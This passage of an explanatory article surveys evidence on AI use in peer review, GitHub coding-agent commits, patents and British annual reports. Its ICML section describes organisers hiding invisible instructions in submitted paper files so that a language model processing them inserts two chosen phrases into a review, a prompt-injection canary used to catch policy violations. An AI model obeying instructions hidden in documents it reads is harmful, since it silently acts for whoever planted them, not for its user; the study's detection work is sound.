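Concealment is probably a large part of the explanation, but many people need not have lied. Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, and those who had broken the rules had good reason to ignore it. If 48% of reviewers under the ban used AI and every respondent was honest, users would only have to be about a third as likely to respond as non-users to produce the survey result. Kim and colleagues also excluded reviewers whom the organisers had caught breaking the ban, but these were only 1% to 2% of all reviewers.

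Award winners were also overrepresented among the respondents. ICML gave its top award for reviewing to 25% of reviewers, but winners made up 41% of those who answered the question about awards. Adjusting for this barely changes the share who admitted breaking the ban (23.3%). The adjustment can't correct for differences in honesty or willingness to respond among reviewers with the same award.

### AI use that leaves no mark

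Under the permissive policy, 91.5% of reviewers reported using AI, but only 63% of reviews showed signs of it. Part of this gap comes from comparing reviewers with reviews, since someone who used AI on only one of five reviews still counts as a user.

Many reviewers also used AI in ways that a detector can't identify. Across both policies, two thirds of those who used AI did so to understand the paper, and more than a third to look into related work. Under the permissive policy, 41% used it to check whether a paper was technically correct. A reviewer who does this and then writes the review without AI leaves no trace of it in the style, even if the model's answer changed their opinion. Polishing was the most common use, at 74%, and Pangram usually labels a carefully polished review as human.

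Surprisingly few of these reviews looked human. If the 91.5% had written every review themselves and used a model only to polish it, the rates that Saha and colleagues measured imply that Pangram would have labelled about 77% of all reviews as human-written, but it labelled only 37%. Many reviewers must have let the model do more than tidy their prose, unless Pangram has become much more sensitive to polishing.

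The survey results are consistent with this. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% of respondents admitted at least one prohibited use, such as having the model draft parts of the review or identify a paper's weaknesses. The rules didn't mention expanding notes into full text, another common use (23%).

### Direct evidence from hidden instructions

ICML's organisers also had a way to catch some violations without using detectors or surveys. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hid an instruction in the files of submitted papers. People reading the paper wouldn't see it, but a language model processing the file could. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance.

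The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the ban. Someone checked each case by hand, for example to make sure that the reviewer wasn't pointing out the hidden instruction. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

The 795 reviews were about 1.5% of those written under the ban, while Pangram found signs of AI in roughly thirty times as many. Both figures can be right, because the hidden instructions worked only if a reviewer gave the file to a model and kept the model's wording. They couldn't detect reviewers who used AI to polish their own text or explain a proof. Some models ignored the instructions, and reviewers could have learned about them, since they were public for almost the whole review period. The method has almost perfect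 specificity but low sensitivity, so its count is a minimum.

In the same test, both phrases appeared in 2.9% of reviews under the permissive policy, where the organisers imposed no penalties. The rate was lower under the ban, which may have discouraged reviewers from copying a model's output. But most reviewers in this comparison were not randomly assigned, and those who preferred the permissive policy may have been more likely to use AI under any rules.

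### Do AI-assisted reviews give higher scores?

The reviews that Pangram flagged as AI-generated differ from the rest, which is evidence that its labels mean something. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that the flagged ICLR 2026 reviews gave scores about one point higher on average. These reviews also put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at a larger scale.

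The earlier *AI Review Lottery* (Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews of the same paper and found a much smaller difference. According to the summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), at least 15.8% of the ICLR reviews in the earlier study were AI-assisted, and their scores were about 0.14 points higher than those of human reviews. An AI-assisted review also raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

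Neither result shows that AI made reviewers more generous, because reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't. The ICML experiment avoids this problem because the organisers randomly chose which papers to move from the permissive policy to the ban. Pangram found signs of AI in 63% of reviews of papers that kept the permissive policy and 41% of reviews of papers moved to the ban. A full point on ICLR's ten-point scale is worth about half a point on ICML's six-point scale. If any kind of AI help raised scores by that much, the 22-percentage-point difference in AI use should have raised the average score under the permissive policy by about 0.1. The actual difference was 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.02, so AI help in general doesn't seem to raise scores by anything close to a full point on ICLR's scale. The effect may be limited to reviews that a model wrote almost entirely,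 or reviewers who have a model write the whole review may be more generous anyway.

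## Finding coding agents in public code repositories

The ICML organisers had to hide phrases in papers to get direct evidence that reviewers had used AI. Such evidence is much easier to find in software, because several popular AI tools add their own names to the work they do.

A *repository* holds a software project's files and its history of *commits*, which are saved sets of changes. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a project, which its maintainers can discuss, accept or reject. Most researchers study GitHub, the most widely used site for hosting repositories, because anyone can read the full history of its public projects.

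### Why coding agents leave labels

The first widely used AI coding tools were autocomplete programs such as the original GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021. They suggest the next few lines in the programmer's editor. An accepted suggestion becomes ordinary text in the file, which the programmer commits under their own name, so the repository contains no record of which lines came from the tool.

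A *coding agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the task, asks to use a tool such as a file editor or a test program, receives the result, and continues until it judges the task complete. Most agents can also run Git, the program that records commits, and write the commit message themselves. Many then add a co-author line, as in this invented example for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent:

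```
Fix crash when the search box is empty

Return an empty list instead of an error,
and add a test for this case.

Co-Authored-By: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The last line follows a convention that programmers already used to credit human co-authors. Its format is nearly always the same, so researchers can search millions of commits for it.

Agents leave other traces. Many projects contain *guidance files*, plain-text instructions that an agent reads before it starts work, for example on how to run the project's tests. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, and many agents read one called AGENTS.md. *Configuration files* hold settings, such as which actions the agent may take without asking. Some agents work through their own GitHub accounts. Others put their changes on a separate *branch* with a recognisable name, such as "codex/fix-login" for OpenAI's Codex.

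Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub for dozens of these marks on 20 October 2025. The table shows the approximate number of matches for the most common mark of each kind.

| Agent | Guidance or configuration files | Author or co-author of commits | Branch names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,000 | 2.7 million | 20,700 |
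| Codex | 3,300 | 305 | 2.1 million |
| Cursor | 98,300 | 206,000 | 209,000 |
| Copilot | 45,300 | 190,000 | 338,000 |
| Aider | 422 | 44,700 | none |

Searching only commits would suggest that hardly anyone used Codex, while searching only branch names would suggest that it was a hundred times as popular as Claude Code. The choice of mark can matter almost as much within a single agent. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) describes a search for Claude's commits in a large archive of public code. Searching by author account found 28,154 commits, and adding the signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157.

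### From marks to a share of projects

To estimate how many projects use agents at all, researchers must therefore combine many marks. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, used 196 search rules for 63 agents and related tools. They started from a list, downloaded in August 2025, of GitHub projects with at least ten stars (a kind of public bookmark), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, as well as a commit in the previous three months. That left 128,018 projects. They then searched the projects' files as of 21 February 2026, and commits and pull requests since January 2025, for marks.

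Some programmers add the names of an agent's files to a list called .gitignore so that Git doesn't upload them. The researchers also counted those entries, since they suggest that someone has set up an agent.

| Projects | Number | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent files in the repository | 12,861 | 10.0% |
| Agent files mentioned only in .gitignore | 2,606 | 2.0% |
| No sign of agent files, but marks in commits or pull requests | 12,951 | 10.1% |
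| Any mark | 28,418 | 22.2% |

The last row is the low end of the estimate, 22.20%. It assumes that projects without any marks don't use agents.

For the high end, the researchers estimated how many users the commit and pull-request marks miss. Of the 15,467 projects in the first two rows, 9,440 (61.03%) also had marks in commits or pull requests. If those marks catch the same share of users among projects without agent files, the 12,951 projects in the third row represent about 21,220 projects (12,951 / 0.6103). Adding the 15,467 gives 36,687, or 28.66% of the sample.

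Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch. Let $F$ be the number of projects with agent files, $C$ the number with marks in commits or pull requests, and $B$ the number with both. The estimated total is

$$N = \frac{F \times C}{B} = \frac{15{,}467 \times 22{,}391}{9{,}440} \approx 36{,}687$$

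The formula assumes that, among projects that use agents, leaving one kind of mark doesn't change the chance of leaving the other. Programmers who switch off co-author lines may also keep agent files out of the repository, which would make the true total higher than the estimate. But agents such as Devin run on their maker's servers and often leave commits without files, which would make it lower. Some projects may also have added a guidance file and then never used the agent. Counting them as users lowers the 61% and inflates the estimate. Actual adoption could therefore be above or below 28.66%, which Robbes and colleagues call a very rough approximation. They think adoption is more likely to be above their low estimate than below it.

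False alarms are rare. Two researchers checked each of about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests. They found no clear errors among the files, eight among the commits and one among the pull requests, although a few cases were borderline, such as an empty guidance file. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) inspected 500 commits that their search had attributed to agents and found every attribution correct. Few detectors of AI text have specificity this high. The sensitivity of the marks is much harder to measure, because nobody has a representative sample of unlabelled agent work.

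### Growth since 2025

Robbes and colleagues have repeated the estimate several times. In October 2025 it was 15% to 19%, and by early April 2026 it had reached 26.46% to 32.89% for almost the same set of projects.

Newer projects use agents much more. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, applied the same method to 12,794 projects created since the end of August 2025. Between 71.83% and 76.15% used agents. Among projects with any AI-assisted commits, these typically made up about 30% of all commits in new projects and 10% in older ones.

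Those figures probably overstate agent use in new projects generally. To enter the sample, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within about seven months, which is easier with an agent. Many of the new projects were also tools for working with coding agents, whose developers would be likely to use agents themselves.

More recently, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars on 16 October 2026. It found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder of 26.3% of them, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. In February, Robbes and colleagues had found agent files of any kind in only 10% of their sample, but that sample included many obscure projects, so the difference doesn't show how much adoption grew over those eight months.

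### Missing and misleading marks

Claude Code has a setting that turns off its co-author line, and Codex users can change the branch prefix. Robbes and colleagues also found guidance files that told Claude Code not to sign commits, and a project that automatically deleted Codex's labels from pull requests. In Zarzycki's census, 7.5% of the repositories whose guidance files had rules about commit messages prohibited naming the AI, about twice as many as required it. Rules about pull requests more often required people to disclose AI use (5.8%) than prohibited it (1.9%).

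A project whose labels disappear may therefore still be using agents. Robbes and colleagues looked at the 500 projects whose share of AI-assisted commits had fallen to zero from the highest levels. Half of them had added or edited an agent's guidance or configuration file after the fall, which a project that had given up on agents would be unlikely to do.

Missing labels can also distort comparisons between groups. Projects about AI agents and language models were much more likely than others to contain agent files, but their share of commits labeled as AI-assisted was average or below. Robbes and colleagues suspect that these developers know the settings better and turn the labels off more often. If so, counting labeled commits makes some of the heaviest users look like moderate ones.

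Files have the opposite weakness, because a single file doesn't show regular use. Hora and Robbes found 2,168 repositories with files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor, but only 1,219 of them had commits that named an agent. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Copilot's configuration files appear in 92,276 projects, while the agent appears in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Sometimes nobody decided to write the instructions. Zarzycki found 93 projects in which a framework or other tool, most often the Next.js web framework, had inserted a block of text into the guidance files. Still, people had edited the guidance in 82% of projects after creating it, so most of these files aren't left over from a single experiment.

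A correct label doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote. One programmer may accept a whole new feature without reading it, while another rewrites most of what the agent produced, and both commits carry the same label. Many projects also "squash" a pull request, which combines all its commits into one. If an agent helped with only some of those commits, Robbes and colleagues have to count the combined commit as AI-assisted. Squashing sometimes deletes the label.

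All these studies miss private code, where most commercial programming takes place. Robbes and colleagues expect use to be higher in industry because employers often pay for agents that volunteers would have to buy themselves. The public repositories of 20 large organisations offer some support, since 17% showed signs of agent files, compared with 12% of the whole sample. The gap between public and private use may be especially large for Copilot. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), from Amplifying, a firm that tracks public agent activity, reports 4.7 million paying Copilot users but finds only about four million commits with Copilot's mark.

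### When a new default looks like new users

A company can multiply the number of labelled commits overnight by changing its tool's default setting. If users later turn the labels off, they can hide real growth, as these invented numbers show:

| | Commits made with the agent | Share of these with a label | Labelled share of all commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels off by default | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
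| Labels on by default | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| A year later, after many users have turned them off | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The first change looks like a sixteenfold increase in adoption. Over the following year, use doubles and the labelled share stays the same.

According to Amplifying, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, labelled almost no commits before February 2026, when its developer began a push to attribute the agent's work. The count rose to roughly a million labelled commits a month in the spring, and Cursor later changed to another format. Anyone relying on the labels alone would date Cursor's success to 2026. In November 2025, one of the signals for Codex stopped working, and Codex briefly seemed to have vanished from Amplifying's index.

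File names can mislead in the same way. Zarzycki found that 74% of the projects that adopted guidance files between January and August 2025 started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17% of those that adopted them from May 2026 onwards. The share fell mainly because projects shifted towards AGENTS.md as a common standard, which Claude Code has also supported since September 2026. A count of new CLAUDE.md files would suggest that Claude Code was becoming less popular, even though the number of commits with its label rose steeply over the same period.

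Researchers can often tell a new default from real growth by looking at projects that already used the tool. People adopt a tool at different times, but a new default affects nearly everyone who installs the update. If labels jump within days of a release while guidance files and other marks stay on trend, the new default is the more likely cause.

### Millions of labelled commits and pull requests

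Some researchers collect the labelled commits themselves, which lets them follow individual developers. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, gathered 7,786,771 public commits that 185,517 people made with Claude's co-author line from January 2025 to January 2026. The number of people making their first labelled commit rose from 11,894 in the second quarter of 2025 to 73,151 in the fourth, and another 52,215 made theirs in January 2026 alone.

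Quispe and Xu treat the first labelled commit as a slightly late sign that someone has started using the agent. In a sample of 5,346 developers, people began working in more programming languages around that time. About two thirds of the increase remained when the researchers left out every commit with Claude's label. This could be because developers used the agent for many commits without its label, or because a new project prompted them both to install the agent and to try new languages.

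AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025, collects pull requests from five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and shows a sharp rise in the number of these pull requests. Pull requests are useful because they also record rejected work, but agents use them differently. Codex users tend to revise the work privately first, while Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public. This affects acceptance rates. Robbes and colleagues cite figures from October 2025 in which maintainers had accepted 87% of Codex's pull requests and 63% of Copilot's, but excluding drafts raised Copilot's rate to 93%. Pull requests also weren't part of Claude Code's workflow until the end of September 2025, so earlier counts largely miss it.

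The number of labelled commits has grown quickly since then. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits rose from 0.7% in the week of 29 September 2025 to 4.5% in the week of 16 March 2026. Over the same period, the weekly total of public commits more than doubled, from 27.7 million to 57.8 million. Labelled Claude commits account for only about 2.4 million of the 30 million increase. Unlabelled AI work and ordinary automated scripts may each explain part of the rest.

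By 30 November 2026, Amplifying had counted 225.8 million commits and pull requests with an agent's mark, up from 136.1 million in late August. Claude Code made 188.2 million of the commits. For scale, GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports nearly one billion commits in 2025. Amplifying's total is a poor guide to which agent does the most work, because it adds Codex's pull requests to other agents' commits. Agents also commit at different intervals. Amplifying finds about 45 labelled commits per Claude Code pull request and about two per Copilot pull request.

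Weekly counts of new pull requests are easier to compare. The next table combines Amplifying's November figures with those from the August and October versions of its *Agent Trends*.

| Agent | One week in August 2026 | One week in October | One week in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 514,000 | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |
| Codex | 172,000 | 334,000 | 286,000 |
| Cursor | 89,205 | 128,000 | 107,000 |
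| Jules (Google) | 22,843 | 27,021 | 9 |
| Copilot agent | 13,954 | 12,966 | 170 |
| Devin | 7,845 | 8,709 | 14,774 |

The near-disappearance of Jules and Copilot is almost certainly a measurement failure. Amplifying describes Copilot's decline as real because it counts Copilot's pull requests exactly, from Copilot's own account or workflow. But it counts Jules the same way, and two products from different companies are unlikely to lose at least 98% of their activity within the same few weeks. A change to their account names or to GitHub's search would better explain both declines.

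The share of pull requests with an agent's mark is also unstable. It was 21% in a sample of 600 in August, 32.5% in a sample that ran to late September, and 17.8% in a sample of 1,990 at the end of November. Chance alone would typically move the last figure by only about one percentage point. But Amplifying samples the most recent pull requests at one moment, so the result may also depend on the time of day and on whether a few accounts are submitting unusually many. The figures suggest that roughly a sixth to a third of new public pull requests carried an agent's mark in autumn 2026, but they don't show a reliable trend within those months.

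### Recognising AI code by its style

These counts leave out code from autocomplete or a chat window, which researchers can find only by examining the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in Python, a widely used programming language. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.

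Their human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. Because programming styles change, they added human solutions from test collections dated 2022 and 2024. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, including its inputs and outputs, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. The two functions did roughly the same job, but the second model couldn't copy the original's style because it never saw the code. The classifier learned to separate the two groups by their wording, comments and the way data moves through the code. Given one new function of each kind, it rated the AI-written one as more likely to be AI 96% of the time.

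The researchers gathered over 30 million commits made by 160,097 developers in six countries from 2019 through 2024, and ran the classifier on five million functions from those commits. By the end of 2024, AI had written an estimated 29% of new Python functions by American developers, the highest share of the six countries.

Explicit traces would have shown almost none of this. When Robbes and colleagues included 2024 in an early run of their analysis, they found extremely little agent use. The 29% must therefore come mainly from autocomplete and chatbots. It describes the period just before agents spread, and there is no equally broad update for 2026. It is also a share of functions, so it can't be compared directly with the 22% to 29% of projects that used agents in February 2026, which may each contain only one AI-assisted commit.

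Daniotti and colleagues also estimated how AI affected developers' output. They compared each developer's commits across quarters, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. An increase from 0% to 29% in the share of functions written by AI was associated with 3.6% more commits. Experienced developers accounted for the whole increase, with a 6.2% gain at that level of use, and the researchers found no significant effect for early-career developers.

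Classifier errors probably make the 3.6% figure too low, because they blur the difference between heavy and light users. But the comparison can't fully separate cause and effect, since someone with a busy quarter might both commit more and use AI more often. Commits are also a crude measure of output. In Robbes and colleagues' data, the typical AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the typical human commit added 11, so an agent could greatly increase the amount of code without changing the number of commits.

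Code classifiers go out of date, as lists of marker words do. Daniotti and colleagues report that their classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real chatbot conversations, and that retraining it on the newer models' code improved its accuracy. Labelled commits could now supply much better training data, because they contain code that agents wrote for real projects. Recent human code is harder to find, since a commit without a label may come from an agent whose user switched the label off.

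## What patents and company filings reveal about AI use

When a commit carries an agent's co-author line, the agent did some of the work. The word "AI" in a patent or an annual report is harder to interpret. A patent for a chip that runs neural networks is about AI even if people wrote all of it. A bank may report that it uses AI to catch fraud, while a cement company may have a chatbot draft an annual report that never mentions AI.

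Researchers can ask three separate questions about patents and company filings: whether AI is the subject, whether the organisation says it uses AI, and whether AI helped to write the text. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found that 65.5% of the annual reports British listed companies published in 2025 mentioned AI, but only 45.2% contained a passage in which the company appeared to describe its own use. Neither figure shows whether AI helped to write the reports. Answering that question requires a different method, such as a detector for AI text. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) used one and reported that 48% of the company press releases on PR Newswire in June 2026 contained AI text.

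### How researchers find AI patents

Patent offices publish descriptions of inventions, but applicants don't have to declare whether an invention involves AI. So researchers usually search for AI patents by classification code, by keyword or with machine learning.

Patent classification codes label the technologies in an invention. The code G06N 3, for example, covers "computing arrangements based on biological models", which mostly means neural networks. Anyone can repeat a search by code, but the search may miss an X-ray machine that relies on a neural network if the patent has only codes for medical equipment.

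Keyword searches can find that machine, but they also find patents that mention AI only in passing. Their results also depend on which terms are in fashion. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, found only 557 new inventions involving "autoregressive models" in 2025, against more than 14,100 involving large language models. Large language models are themselves autoregressive, meaning they generate each token from the ones before it. WIPO suspects that applicants have switched to the newer term.

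In the machine-learning approach, researchers give a program examples of AI patents and other patents, and it learns to score the rest. It can recognise an AI invention described in unusual wording, but it may be hard to tell why it accepted a particular patent.

Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, compared four definitions on US patents from 1990 to 2019.

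| How the definition identifies AI patents | Patents found | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords for neural networks, robotics and language processing | 54,000 | Accelerating |
| Citations of AI research | 178,000 | Slowing |
| WIPO's method, covering software and hardware | 159,000 | Accelerating |
| The US patent office's machine-learning method, which includes other inventions that use AI | 595,000 | Slowing |
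| At least one of the four | 732,000 | |

AI patents made up between 3% and 17% of all US patents in 2019, depending on the definition. Only 1.4% of the 732,000 patents, or about 10,000, met all four definitions.

The 1.4% figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the keyword search found so few patents that the four definitions could have agreed on at most about 7% of the total. But even among the patents it found, fewer than one in five met all three other definitions. The published totals also imply that at least two thirds of the 732,000 patents met only one definition.

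The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion about whether AI invention is speeding up or slowing down. But under every definition, a few firms held a large share of AI patents, and the inventions had the broad reach that economists expect of a general-purpose technology such as electricity. Hötte and colleagues recommend using several definitions before drawing conclusions for policy.

### Families, applications and grants

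More recent counts also use different units. WIPO found more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025. *Inventing AI* (2026), by the patent data supplier IFI Claims, reports 209,518 AI patent applications for the same year. According to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), IFI also counted 107,279 AI patents granted.

A patent family is a group of patent documents for the same invention. Suppose a company invents a translation device and applies for a patent in the United States, Japan and Germany. The American and Japanese offices approve it, and the German office refuses. That makes one family, three applications and two grants. The grants may come years after the applications.

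Applications should therefore outnumber families, but WIPO's count of families is twice IFI's count of applications. WIPO and IFI must be defining AI differently or searching different collections of national patents.

For generative AI, the two counts are much closer. WIPO found 37,808 families, and IFI's 23% share comes to about 48,000 applications. Most of this difference could arise because WIPO counts families and IFI counts applications. WIPO reports that about 9% of these families include publications in at least two jurisdictions. If those families averaged three applications each and the rest had one, together they would contain about 44,000 applications. So WIPO and IFI seem to disagree mainly over which older or more ordinary kinds of software count as AI.

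IFI describes its 209,518 applications as filed in 2025, but it probably counted applications published that year, as WIPO did with patent families. Patent offices typically publish an application about 18 months after filing, so most applications filed in 2025 were still confidential when IFI released its analysis in mid-2026. If IFI did count by filing date, its total is far from complete.

Percentages are also easy to mix up. Axios reports that 16% of AI patents worldwide involve generative AI and 15% involve AI agents. In IFI's own analysis, those are the shares for US applications, and the worldwide shares are 23% for generative AI and 9% for AI agents.

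### Why patents are a poor guide to deployment

A patent shows that someone claims to have invented something. The owner may never build it, and a company that uses AI every day may have nothing to patent. For example, an accounting firm can buy chatbot subscriptions for its whole staff without filing a patent.

The developers of widely used models also patent very little. IFI attributes 35 applications to OpenAI and eight to Anthropic, and it found no relevant patents for DeepSeek or xAI. Samsung, by contrast, applied for 2,162 AI patents in 2025. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and moving quickly. Ranking companies by their patents would therefore give a badly wrong picture of whose models people use most.

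A single company can also distort the totals. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank became the largest owner of generative-AI patents, with 2,985 families. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they were published in 2025. The worldwide number of new generative-AI families doubled that year, from 18,862 to 37,808, and SoftBank accounts for roughly a sixth of the increase. It is also the main reason Japan overtook South Korea in WIPO's country ranking.

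The SoftBank filings date from the first full year after ChatGPT's release, but the publication delay makes them appear as a burst of activity in 2025. In 2023, there were 881 patent families for inventions based on large language models, compared with 2,370 for those based on generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing images. Most of the patents published that year came from applications written before anyone had used ChatGPT. With an 18-month delay, the patents published in 2025 mostly reflect applications from mid-2023 to mid-2024, so they contain little information about the coding agents that spread in 2025 and 2026.

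Patents are useful for finding out what companies are trying to invent. The number of new patent families that involve software or code rose from 339 in 2023 to 1,616 in 2025, which fits the growing commercial interest in coding tools. Finding out whether anyone uses the inventions would require other evidence.

### Did AI write the patent?

Patent lawyers have an obvious use for language models because applications are long and follow strict conventions, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of patents, or of patent text, that AI wrote. The research so far consists of tests on patents whose origin is known.

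*A statistical approach of distinguishing patent abstracts written by human* (2026) compares the vocabulary of 500 abstracts from patent applications filed in Taiwan in 2020 with that of matching abstracts written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote each one from either the patent's title or the original abstract.

Their method borrows from ecology, where researchers measure how many species live in a forest and how evenly the animals are spread among them. Here the words are the species. The *type-token ratio* is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Long texts repeat themselves more, so researchers standardise the ratio to make texts of different lengths comparable. *Entropy* also takes account of how evenly a text uses its words:

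$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is word $i$'s share of the text. If a text uses four words equally often, its entropy is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). If one of the words makes up 85% of the text and the other three 5% each, the entropy drops to 0.59.

A handful of such measures separated the human abstracts from ChatGPT's about as well as a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, with far less computing. But the researchers caution that the differences apply to text generated under their restricted conditions. In practice, a patent lawyer may give the model engineers' notes, drawings and an earlier application, and then rewrite the result.

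Researchers could already use a mixture model to estimate the share of AI-written patents. Old patents provide a large human baseline, so they would need only a realistic sample of AI-written patents. They couldn't rely on applicants to identify these. According to Solve Intelligence's *USPTO’s Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the US patent office neither prohibits AI drafting nor imposes a general duty to disclose it, although the person who signs a document must have reviewed it. Even good estimates would be about a year and a half behind current practice because of the publication delay.

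### AI in British annual reports

Annual reports give more direct evidence of AI use, because companies describe their own operations in them. British companies must also describe their principal risks, and auditors check that this part of the report is consistent with the accounts. Jaworski and Sutton collected 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in London or on the smaller Aquis exchange. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, apart from 339 from the first months of 2026.

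They first searched the reports for AI terms, such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and the names of AI products. Broader phrases such as "digital transformation" didn't count. The search produced 24,189 passages, each with two paragraphs of context on either side.

A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then classified the passages in two stages. In the first, it labelled each passage by whether the company described its own use of AI, a risk from AI, an outside supplier of AI or actual harm that AI had caused. A passage could have several of these labels. The model labelled a passage general if it mentioned AI but fit none of these categories, and rejected it if the search term did not refer to AI. In the second stage, it classified the kind of risk, identified the supplier and rated how specific the passage was.

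| Year of publication | Any mention of AI | Company says it uses AI | AI as a risk | AI supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.8% | 13.8% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 28.4% | 22.5% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 2023 | 36.8% | 25.8% | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 2024 | 55.2% | 36.8% | 30.4% | 14.6% |
| 2025 | 65.5% | 45.2% | 41.2% | 19.2% |

These figures are shares of documents, and some companies filed several versions of the same report. Counting each company once barely changes the result for 2025, when 46.7% of companies said they used AI. The years are when the reports were published. Most reports published in 2023 cover financial years that ended in 2022, which helps explain why risk mentions did not triple until 2024.

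In the early reports from 2026, the share describing AI use had risen to 63.1% and the share describing risk to 66.4%. Those reports come from only 207 companies, and companies that publish early in the year may differ from the rest.

### How accurate are the labels?

Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's labels with a person's on 474 passages from 30 reports. They measured *recall*, the share of qualifying passages that the model found (like a detector's sensitivity), and *precision*, the share of labelled passages that deserved the label. Together these imply how many passages the model labelled.

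| Label | Passages that qualified | Passages the model labelled | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses AI | 147 | about 250 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| AI as a risk | 101 | about 120 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| AI supplier | 33 | about 45 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The model missed very little but labelled many passages wrongly, especially as descriptions of AI use, so the 45.2% for 2025 is probably too high. The size of the error depends on how many labelled passages each report has, because one correct passage is enough for a report to count. If every report had only one, the error rates in the table would reduce the 45.2% to about 27%. Many reports must have several, so the true share of reports in which a company says it uses AI is probably between 27% and 45.2%.

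The errors may also exaggerate the growth. General mentions of AI spread from 12.2% of reports in 2020 to 56.1% in 2025, so there were many more passages that the model could mislabel as actual use. Even if every label from 2020 was correct and the true share for 2025 was only 27%, the share of reports describing AI use would still have doubled, so the errors are unlikely to have created the upward trend.

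The check has weaknesses. One person labelled the passages, then reviewed every disagreement with the model while knowing the model's answer, which may have favoured the model. All the passages came from large companies' reports from 2023 and 2024. The recall figures cover only passages that passed the keyword search, so a company that called its AI an "intelligent system" would not count as a miss.

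### Plenty of risk, little detail

A company that mentions AI as a risk may have thought hard about it or copied a sentence from a competitor. To separate the two, the model rated each risk passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. Boilerplate passages said only that AI is changing fast and might affect the business. Moderate passages named a specific area, such as the cost of complying with AI regulation. Substantive passages described how the harm could happen and included something concrete, such as a budget, a named system or a measurable target.

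In 2025, 643 reports (41.2% of all reports that year) mentioned AI risk, but the model rated only 67 (4.3%) as substantive. It rated most of the others as moderate rather than pure boilerplate. The substantive share of reports mentioning AI risk has stayed near 10% since 2023, so companies have written much more about AI risk without becoming more specific.

Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages had, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones counts as vague. The 4.3% is therefore the share of reports in which most passages are substantive, although the two authors describe it as the share that contain substantive risk disclosure. The share with at least one substantive passage is at least 4.3% and could be considerably higher.

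By the same measure, companies were more specific about using AI. A third of the reports that described AI use were substantive, or about 15% of all reports in 2025. This figure is probably better evidence of actual deployment than the 45.2% of reports that described AI use at all.

The most common risks were competitive or strategic (27.4% of reports), followed by cybersecurity (25.7%) and operational or technical problems (24.2%). Reports of misinformation risks, including deepfakes, rose from one in 2020 to 162 in 2025. These categories are less reliable than the broad labels. Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's choices with the person's by dividing the number of categories both chose by the number either chose. If the person chose two categories and the model chose those two plus two more, the score would be 0.5. The average for risk categories was 0.33. The researchers think many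 of the model's extra choices were reasonable, but small differences between categories don't mean much.

Rules affect what companies disclose. Among companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller firms, 30.4% of the 2025 reports described AI use but only 6.4% mentioned AI as a risk. For the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. AIM companies also have to describe their principal risks, but the corporate governance code for larger companies doesn't bind them. The roughly tenfold gap in risk mentions therefore doesn't measure how much riskier AI is for large companies. The AIM figures are also less certain, since the researchers' main data source covered only about 28% of these companies.

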